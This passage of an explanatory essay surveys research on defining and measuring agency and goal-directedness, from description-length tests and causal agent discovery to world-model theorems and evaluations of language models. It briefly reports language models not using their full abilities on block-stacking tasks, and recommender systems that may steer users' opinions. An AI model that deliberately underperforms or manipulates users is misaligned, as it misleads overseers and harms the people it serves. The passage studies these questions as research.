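| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle goes straight to the balloon, describing it as an agent takes 6.85 fewer nats than describing it as a device. Since *e*^6.85 is about 940, the odds are about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. When it runs in circles, the odds are well over 200 million to 1 that it is a device. Describing it as an agent then takes more nats than the 34.66 needed to guess each of its 25 moves blindly, so the agent description is worse than none. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. When the triangle wanders to the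 blue balloon, the odds are still nearly 100,000 to 1 that it is an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach without trying.

The random moves show a limitation of the method. Blind guessing would have a loss of 138.63 nats, so neither description predicts the moves well. Bayes' rule still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because the calculation divides all the probability between the two descriptions without allowing for the possibility that neither is right.

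The result for the triangle that switches goals depends heavily on which hypotheses are included. If every agent must keep the same goal throughout, describing this triangle as an agent takes 92.14 nats, and the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device. If the mixture includes agents that occasionally switch goals, the description takes only 30.30 nats, as in the table, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. Similarly, the method would classify a triangle that ran in circles for exercise as a device, because exercise isn't one of the four goals. The method also ignores what the triangle would have done if its moves had had different effects.

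Even the equal starting odds are a choice. An observer who thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would still slightly favour a device after seeing the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon. The starting odds matter less as evidence builds up, and the same observer would have no doubt that the triangle that switched goals was an agent.

Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The network only reacts, picking a move directly from the position without looking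 ahead. But a description of its reactions would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On this account, something that only reacts can be an agent, whereas Heyes and Dickinson's tests for rats were designed to exclude such cases.

The theory can also describe observers like the Martians, who can calculate without limit. Suppose the mixture of devices included every program a computer could run, with shorter programs given more weight. Some of these programs would work out what an agent would do and then do it. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most a fixed number of extra nats, however long one watched, so the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed a certain limit. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, since running time matters to any observer with limited computing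 power.

### Four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for minimal agency into four, and argue that applying any of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

An agent must be an individual, so one has to decide where it ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network, or around only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. The choice matters because the agent's best policy can depend on it.

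An agent must be the source of what it does. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. But checking this with a causal model requires choosing which variables to include, and a model of the same system with different variables may contain no agent.

The system also needs a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we can find a goal for anything that has outputs. We can say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a well-known result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, all its actions are equally good, so anything it does is consistent with that "goal". We therefore need a further principle, such as a preference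 for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

Finally, an agent must adapt to its inputs. A thermostat seems to adapt because it turns the heater on when the room gets cold, but one could equally say that it never adapts because it always follows the same rule. The answer depends on which changes in behaviour one counts as adaptation.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments". They make a good case that anyone who attributes agency has to make choices, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary. As worded, their claims about boundaries and sources of action are only that more than one choice is plausible. A doctor with two plausible diagnoses would still be wrong to choose between them by tossing a coin.

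Something can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A passenger walking to the dining car moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 105 relative to the track. Speed has a value only relative to a frame, but once the frame is chosen, a measurement can be right or wrong, and anyone can convert one answer into the other. Frames for agency are less interchangeable, because some predict behaviour much better than others.

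The argument about goals shows why that matters. A goal that values everything at zero is consistent with all behaviour, so it predicts none. For the triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, it makes all four moves equally likely at every step, which gives the actual route a negative log probability of at least 91.5 nats. The hypothesis that the triangle wanted one of the balloons gives 72.04 nats, making the route about 280 million times more probable. Neither goal rules out the behaviour, but choosing between them is hardly arbitrary. Allowing agents to switch goals is likewise a choice that reverses a verdict, and there is an excellent reason to make it, because it predicts that triangle's moves far better than either alternative.

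Preferring frames that predict well is a further commitment, as Abel and colleagues might reply, but the same commitment applies to every scientific classification, so it would not make agency any more arbitrary than species or diseases. They mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave open whether it can be defended. If it can, they should drop the word "arbitrary" and keep the sensible claim that one has to state a frame before measuring agency.

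People could still reasonably disagree about how many errors to accept in return for a simpler description, as Brown and Jones might. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are so evenly matched that observers can largely choose whether to call it an agent. But nobody has found a frame in which attributing goals to a rock improves predictions of what it will do.

### Does it matter what is inside?

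Some realists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, have held that good predictions aren't enough, and that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett treats the brain's structure as a separate question. He thinks the pattern in people's behaviour is beyond doubt, and a matching pattern in the brain is likely but not certain. His pictures of black bars show how a pattern can appear in the output without a matching pattern in the process that produced it. One program prints perfect bars and then adds stray dots. Another starts with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly picks a small group, turning all of it black or white to match the majority. The results look much the same, although only the first program starts with exact bars.

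Similarly, a rat that presses a lever out of habit can look just like one that is pursuing the food. Someone who says both are pursuing food is wrong about the first rat, even if their predictions have been perfect so far. This supports the realists, but Dennett can accept it, because the rats behave differently once an experimenter makes the food unpleasant. The two views differ more clearly over AlphaGo's policy network. It plays as if it wanted to win, which may be enough to count as agency for Dennett, but someone who thinks pursuing a goal involves comparing possible futures will say that the network only reacts.

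A system's behaviour can reveal much about its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which treatment works. An experimenter varies how often the factor is present, tells the agent the frequency, and notes when it switches treatments. If the agent is trying to cure patients, it will switch when both treatments seem equally promising, so the experimenter can infer how effective it believes each one is. If the agent chooses well every time, an observer can repeat this for many such changes and reconstruct a causal model of the relevant part of the world from the agent's choices alone.

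The theorem doesn't show whether the agent contains such a model in any recognisable form. It also requires the observer to know the agent's goal already. As Levine notes, if the goal is unknown, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. If a delivery drone puts a pizza down on a motorway, it may have been trying to reach the customer with a faulty map, or aiming for the motorway with an accurate one. An engineer who could find and read the map inside the drone would know which explanation was correct.

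## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Someone who cannot open up a drone could still test it for this by changing what its actions do and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails the test, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run past. Someone who judged only by results might still think the rock wanted to stop the water, since hardly anything could stop it better. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

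### Causes and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. In an example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who take the same approach to agency, one node stands for whether Mr Jones's sprinkler is on and another for how green his grass is. To test for an arrow, one intervenes, which means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing it. Turning on the sprinkler makes the grass greener, but painting the grass green does not turn on the sprinkler, so the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

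This graph doesn't show why Mr Jones waters his lawn. To show that, we add a mechanism variable for each node, which represents the rule that determines the node's value. The grass's mechanism is the way its colour depends on water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy. Suppose somebody replaces the lawn with a kind of grass that needs less water. If Mr Jones then waters less, there is an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy. This arrow points the opposite way from the one between the sprinkler and the grass, because the effect of watering on the grass influences how much he waters. To find agents, Kenton and colleagues look for arrows like this one.

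### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it chose to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

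P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left succeeds the other 30% of the time. An experimenter can now change the floor, the cheese or both.

| *p* (mouse goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese is on the right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
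| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to going left if only one of the probabilities changes, but keep going right if both do. A wind-up toy that always goes right does as well as the mouse in the first row, but it still goes right in the second and third. The mouse is therefore an agent and the toy is not, although the first row alone is not enough to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison of description lengths would not help here, because a single choice between two moves already has the shortest possible description.

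The mouse needs a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the same squares many times, with the new probabilities throughout, and recording what it does once it has finished learning. If someone moves the cheese once without the mouse knowing, we can't conclude anything from its failure to respond.

Kenton and colleagues' test is easier to pass than outcome devaluation, in which rats have to adjust their behaviour before pressing the lever has brought them the spoiled reward. An animal could pass Kenton's test by slowly dropping actions that are no longer rewarded, without any belief about what its actions cause.

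### Finding the goal

The experimenter starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms, and does not need to know beforehand which variable is a decision or what the mouse wants. To test whether one item on the list directly affects another, the experimenter varies the first, holds the rest of the list fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. For the mouse, this gives arrows to its policy from the slipperiness of the floor and the location of the cheese.

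To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter cuts variables off from their effects. If the mouse is equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so that is the goal. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to where it ends up, it should also stop adapting to the location of the cheese. If it kept adapting, it could hardly be doing so to get the cheese.

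Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice available after a change, which real mice don't always do. Another is that only decisions respond to changes in this goal-directed way. This is very close to their definition of an agent, so the proof shows that the procedure finds agents as they define them, but gives no independent reason to accept the definition. When the assumptions fail, the procedure makes mistakes. For example, it counts a person and a robot as one agent if they share a goal.

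Kenton and colleagues' test can still catch errors in graphs that people draw by intuition. Some researchers worry that systems which recommend content will push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the system's policy. By the test, the system may then be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

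### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose a thermostat controls a heater, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the cooler stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

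They take the same view of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Once training has stopped, the policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it is not an agent by itself. Training it again in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's frozen policy network would keep playing for more, so by their test it is not an agent. Orseau and colleagues' account can still treat it as one, because "it wants to win at Go" describes its moves so briefly.

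MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. An *E. coli* cell that swims towards a sugar it cannot digest will probably keep doing so, but its descendants might evolve to ignore the sugar. The test would then count the lineage, but not the cell, as an agent with respect to that sugar.

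The test is hard to accept as an account of who is acting. A newly hatched turtle crawling towards the sea might keep crawling if the sea became deadly, but the turtle is still the one crawling. The test is more convincing as a way to find where a behaviour's purpose comes from. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

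The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Someone who records where the mouse ends up but doesn't know about the cheese will conclude that it wants to be on the right, because it changes direction whenever the floor makes that necessary. Similarly, a common design for learning systems has one component that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents with different goals, but in a coarser model the whole system is one agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

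### A language model with fixed weights

Like the frozen policy, a language model usually stays fixed while people are using it, in the sense that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. It can still adapt, because its output depends on the text it is given, which can include information about what its actions do. Suppose an AI agent has one command for archiving files and another for deleting them, and somebody swaps the two. If the agent reads about the swap, or notices that files are disappearing, and uses the other command from then on, it has adapted to the change while its weights stayed the same.

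MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, and suggest that these models probably belong with the agents that learn from others. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into one that allows for degrees. They describe a thermostat as unable to adapt, a language model as adapting through context without changing its parameters, and a person as able to rethink how they learn. Neither group runs the 2022 test on a language model. It seems to follow, though, that a model with fixed weights can pass the test for changes it can find out about and respond to.

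Whether the message about the swapped commands is an observation under the model's old policy or a reason to adopt a new one depends on how the experimenter sets up the model. One could object that the policy never changed, because a policy already covers every possible history of observations, including this message. A thermostat with a switch marked "heat" and "cool" also behaves correctly if somebody flips the switch after replacing the heater, and that hardly makes it an agent. But this objection would also rule out people as agents, because one could describe a person as following a single fixed rule for responding to everything that happens to them.

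We can separate the cases better by asking how many changes a system can handle. The thermostat's switch handles one change, which its designers foresaw. A language model that handles many changes nobody planned for must find the right response some other way. Miehling and colleagues thought that language models could draw only on correlations between prompts and responses, and had no model of what their actions would cause. Mathematical results on agents that handle many changes suggest a way to check this from a system's behaviour.

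### What a versatile agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions after each of a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. This is the theorem behind Levine's example of the two treatments. The paper measures performance by regret, how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. The model an observer can reconstruct is almost always exact if the agent has no regret, and when regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it.

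In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects. The doctor must judge which patients are at risk without first making random decisions to see what happens. To judge correctly across many such moves, the doctor needs to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases relate to symptoms. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnoses, so it excludes the mouse on the ice.

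*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do affect their environment. It varies the goal and keeps the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a fixed probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent's goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

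The proof involves offering the agent bets. Suppose a mouse follows instructions perfectly, and we want to work out how slippery the floor is from its choices. We tell it to choose right from the middle square 100 times, returning after each attempt. It can succeed either by landing on the right at most *r* times or by landing there more than *r* times. We require a different first move for each option so we can see which one it has picked. The mouse should land on the right about 75 times, so "more than *r*" is the safer bet if *r* is 50, and "at most *r*" is safer if *r* is 90. As we raise *r* from zero, the mouse switches bets at 75, so we can infer that *P* is about 0.75.

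An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bet on 100 attempts has 201 subgoals, made up of the first move plus each attempt and its result. With *P* = 0.75, the error is at most about 0.04 for a perfect agent and about 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does this well on goals this long.

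An agent that only has to succeed at the next step doesn't need such a model. To land on the right in one move, the mouse only has to know that choosing right works better than choosing left, not how much better. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses well.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

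An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with a changed environment. If two features of the environment are correlated at any given moment, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It may need to know which is the cause once somebody interferes with one of them.

Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy determines a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The paper's title uses "contain" in this limited sense, in which a lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent has anything like the internal beliefs that Fodor required. It also doesn't imply that everything with a world model is an agent, since a weather simulation has a world model but no goals.

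### Good models of some places

The theorem covers only agents that follow a fixed, non-random policy and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If an agent may choose at random, the guaranteed estimates are less accurate, and the proof works only if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

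The theorem also holds for agents that cannot see everything, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can carry out the instructions in the proof by wandering at random, since there is no time limit, so it only has to choose the right bet at the start. It can also achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals are about the true states. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, the conclusion can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, no action affects what the agent will see, so it can do perfectly without knowing anything about the world.

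*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents are ever as generally competent as the theorem requires. It proves that if a less than optimal agent chooses its actions based on the current state and its goal, then for any fixed standard, however low, there is some long goal on which the agent falls below it. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve each subgoal is only about 37% as likely to achieve a hundred in a row. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which requires competence only on goals up to a chosen length, but it suggests that real agents will have accurate models of only some parts of their environment.

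Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using bets much like those offered to the mouse. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions where it failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The test requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them. This is a serious practical limitation, because the test cannot verify what an agent knows about places we have not measured.

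They also prove that when an agent does badly, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. An agent that wanders around the maze may have a wrong map, or it may have the right map and plan badly, and an observer cannot tell which from its choices alone.

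## How can goal-directedness be measured?

Kenton and colleagues' causal definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but goal-directedness can also vary in degree, since a mouse can pursue cheese more or less consistently. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure both in an AI system, or to show that it has neither. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness since 2024, which differ mainly in what they compare a system's behaviour with.

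### Predicting a mouse better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal helps to predict what it does. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves one way. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goal can only give each direction a probability of 1/2. If the observer thinks the mouse wants cheese, they can predict its moves better, but they have to allow for mistakes.

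MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it pursues it. For a single decision, this policy gives action *a* the probability

P_β(*a*) = exp(β × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*a*′)),

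where EU is expected utility, the sum runs over all available actions *a*′, and β stands for competence. If β is zero, the choice is random. If β is large, the mouse nearly always makes the best choice, and if β is very negative, it nearly always makes the worst. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse goes to the cheese with a probability of 0.8 when β = ln 2.

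Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For one decision with *n* possible actions, it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. In words, it is how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than blind guessing does, at whichever level of competence fits best. For the mouse, the best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and guessing has one of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

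The score can be read as the average amount of evidence each decision provides. An observer who already knew how reliable the mouse was would typically need about 24 decisions to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it was pursuing cheese rather than moving at random. Seven decisions would be enough if the mouse never missed.

A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, with a very negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they mention that one could give such scores a minus sign. The high score seems right, since avoiding cheese is a good goal for a mouse that dislikes it. But we also need to look at β to know whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

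When an agent's goal is unknown, one can score its behaviour against many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with simulated agents on a windy grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top edge. An agent that took the best route to a goal one square long scored 37.8 nats. When the goal was three squares long, the best agent for it scored only 16.8. More policies reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But when a neural network searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the specified one.

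The result depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, the "goal" of taking exactly those actions predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also warn that a system may score low because the measurement leaves out the outcome it pursues.

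The wind-up toy that always goes right is a harder case. On the icy floor of the earlier example, where going right is the better choice, the toy scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that wants the cheese. This is because MEG compares behaviour only with random choice, and the toy is far from random. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, compared agents with simple devices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that also measuring behaviour in altered environments may help. If we did this for all four combinations of floor and cheese, using the same β throughout, the mouse would still score 0.69 per decision, but the toy would score zero because it goes the wrong way in half of them.

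### Could it have done better?

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care very much. Its MEG is 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by asking how fully a system uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

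GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, and choosing at random would get it half the time. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, the mouse is doing as well as it can, and GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is perfect, GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A negative score means the system does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenters have underestimated its abilities.

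A system's abilities are difficult to determine. Everitt and colleagues tested language models on a whole task and, separately, on the smaller tasks that make it up. The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%.

| Task | What the model had to do |
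|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

In one of the smaller tasks, for example, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. A simulation then used the model's errors on this task to work out how tall a tower it could have built. The simulation added the errors to the blocks' true heights and stacked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations was the performance that the model's abilities allowed.

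Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and seemed to fall slightly short only when they had to measure blocks as part of a larger task. Every model took fewer measurements per block in a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built without taking any more.

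The scores reflect more than how well the models performed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the plan-and-execute task but scored very high because they built about as well as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building on its own but did no better than the others in the full task. All the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly general property of the models.

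Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its towers were not as good as its abilities allowed.

A low score does not have to mean a lack of effort. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that agents which get most individual steps right still often fail the whole task, perhaps because they are bad at noticing and undoing an early mistake. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always understood how the parts of a task fitted together, though for some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The Gemini models also generally did better on the smaller tasks, done one after another in a single conversation, than on the full task, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem.

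The number of measurements is the best evidence that effort matters, since a model that can measure a block five times is almost certainly able to do so when it has four other blocks. But the model may have been balancing accuracy against something else, as developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly. The test only measures how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model that scores poorly may still be pursuing other goals, just as an animal does when it stops looking for food to save energy.

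These models are long superseded, and no results for newer ones appear to have been published. Repeating the test unchanged might not be very informative, because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, according to *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study. That leaves almost no room to see whether later models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues stress that the two models still fell short on some tasks, which could be true even with scores that high. The post also points out that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, when performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many different settings.

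### Reading the map inside

Someone who sees a delivery drone leave a pizza on a motorway can't tell whether the drone had the wrong goal or a faulty map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to answer this kind of question by testing an agent's behaviour and attempting to read its internal map.

The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model received a grid written out as text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

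About 97% of the model's moves on the smallest grids were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was looking for the goal and not relying on a habit such as going right.

Arghal and colleagues then put a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys are worth collecting in games. This looks like the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, although the model made few wrong moves overall. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol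 called FIT-Eval that grades systems on how steadily they pursue a goal, including whether they stick to it when somebody tries to redirect them.

Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the grid by training a second, much smaller network, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. Given this activity and a square's coordinates, the probe classified the square as open, a wall, the goal or the model's own position. It was right about 70% of the time. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate at identifying walls. Its overall accuracy also fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its next move to 60% afterwards.

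Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes will count as right on a wrong map by chance. The true map also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. About 87% of the moves were right on the true map, against 82.5% on the decoded one. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the true map, depending on grid size. The model seems to have information about the grid that the probe misses. Arghal and colleagues get a better fit when they allow several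 possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using the model's activity from before it reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. Using activity from after reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The model may form a rough plan when it reads the grid and then concentrate on the next move.

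A model can contain a map without using it. To test whether the model used its map, Arghal and colleagues replaced part of its internal activity on one grid with activity from a grid where the goal or starting position was different. If the model relied on the replaced part, its move should have changed. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer did, but only at certain points in the text. This fits a map spread across many layers, but leaves open whether the map the probe reads guides the model. The study also covers only one model and one kind of task, with the whole grid visible. On partly hidden grids, the models performed so badly that the researchers couldn't tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness.

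The three approaches hold different things fixed:

| Measure | What it compares behaviour with | What the experimenter has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Random choice | A set of possible goals and the outcomes they concern |
| Everitt and colleagues | The best performance the system's abilities allow | A goal, and a separate test of each ability |
| Arghal and colleagues | The best moves on the true map and on the decoded map | A goal, and examples from which a probe can learn to read the map |

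### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are versions of the mouse example.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, is zero when an agent cannot influence the outcome in question. If there is no cheese to find, for example, all of a mouse's routes have the same expected utility, so the goal of getting cheese predicts its route no better than chance, whatever level of competence we assume. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence, because a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is desperate for cheese. They respond to the zero score by arguing that it is also the highest possible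 score in this case. That would matter if MEG were a percentage of the maximum, but it measures the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal, and here there is none.

A score of zero can be misleading, because a hungry mouse searching a maze with no cheese scores zero but surely wants food. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. The obvious remedy is to put cheese back in the maze and see what the mouse does.

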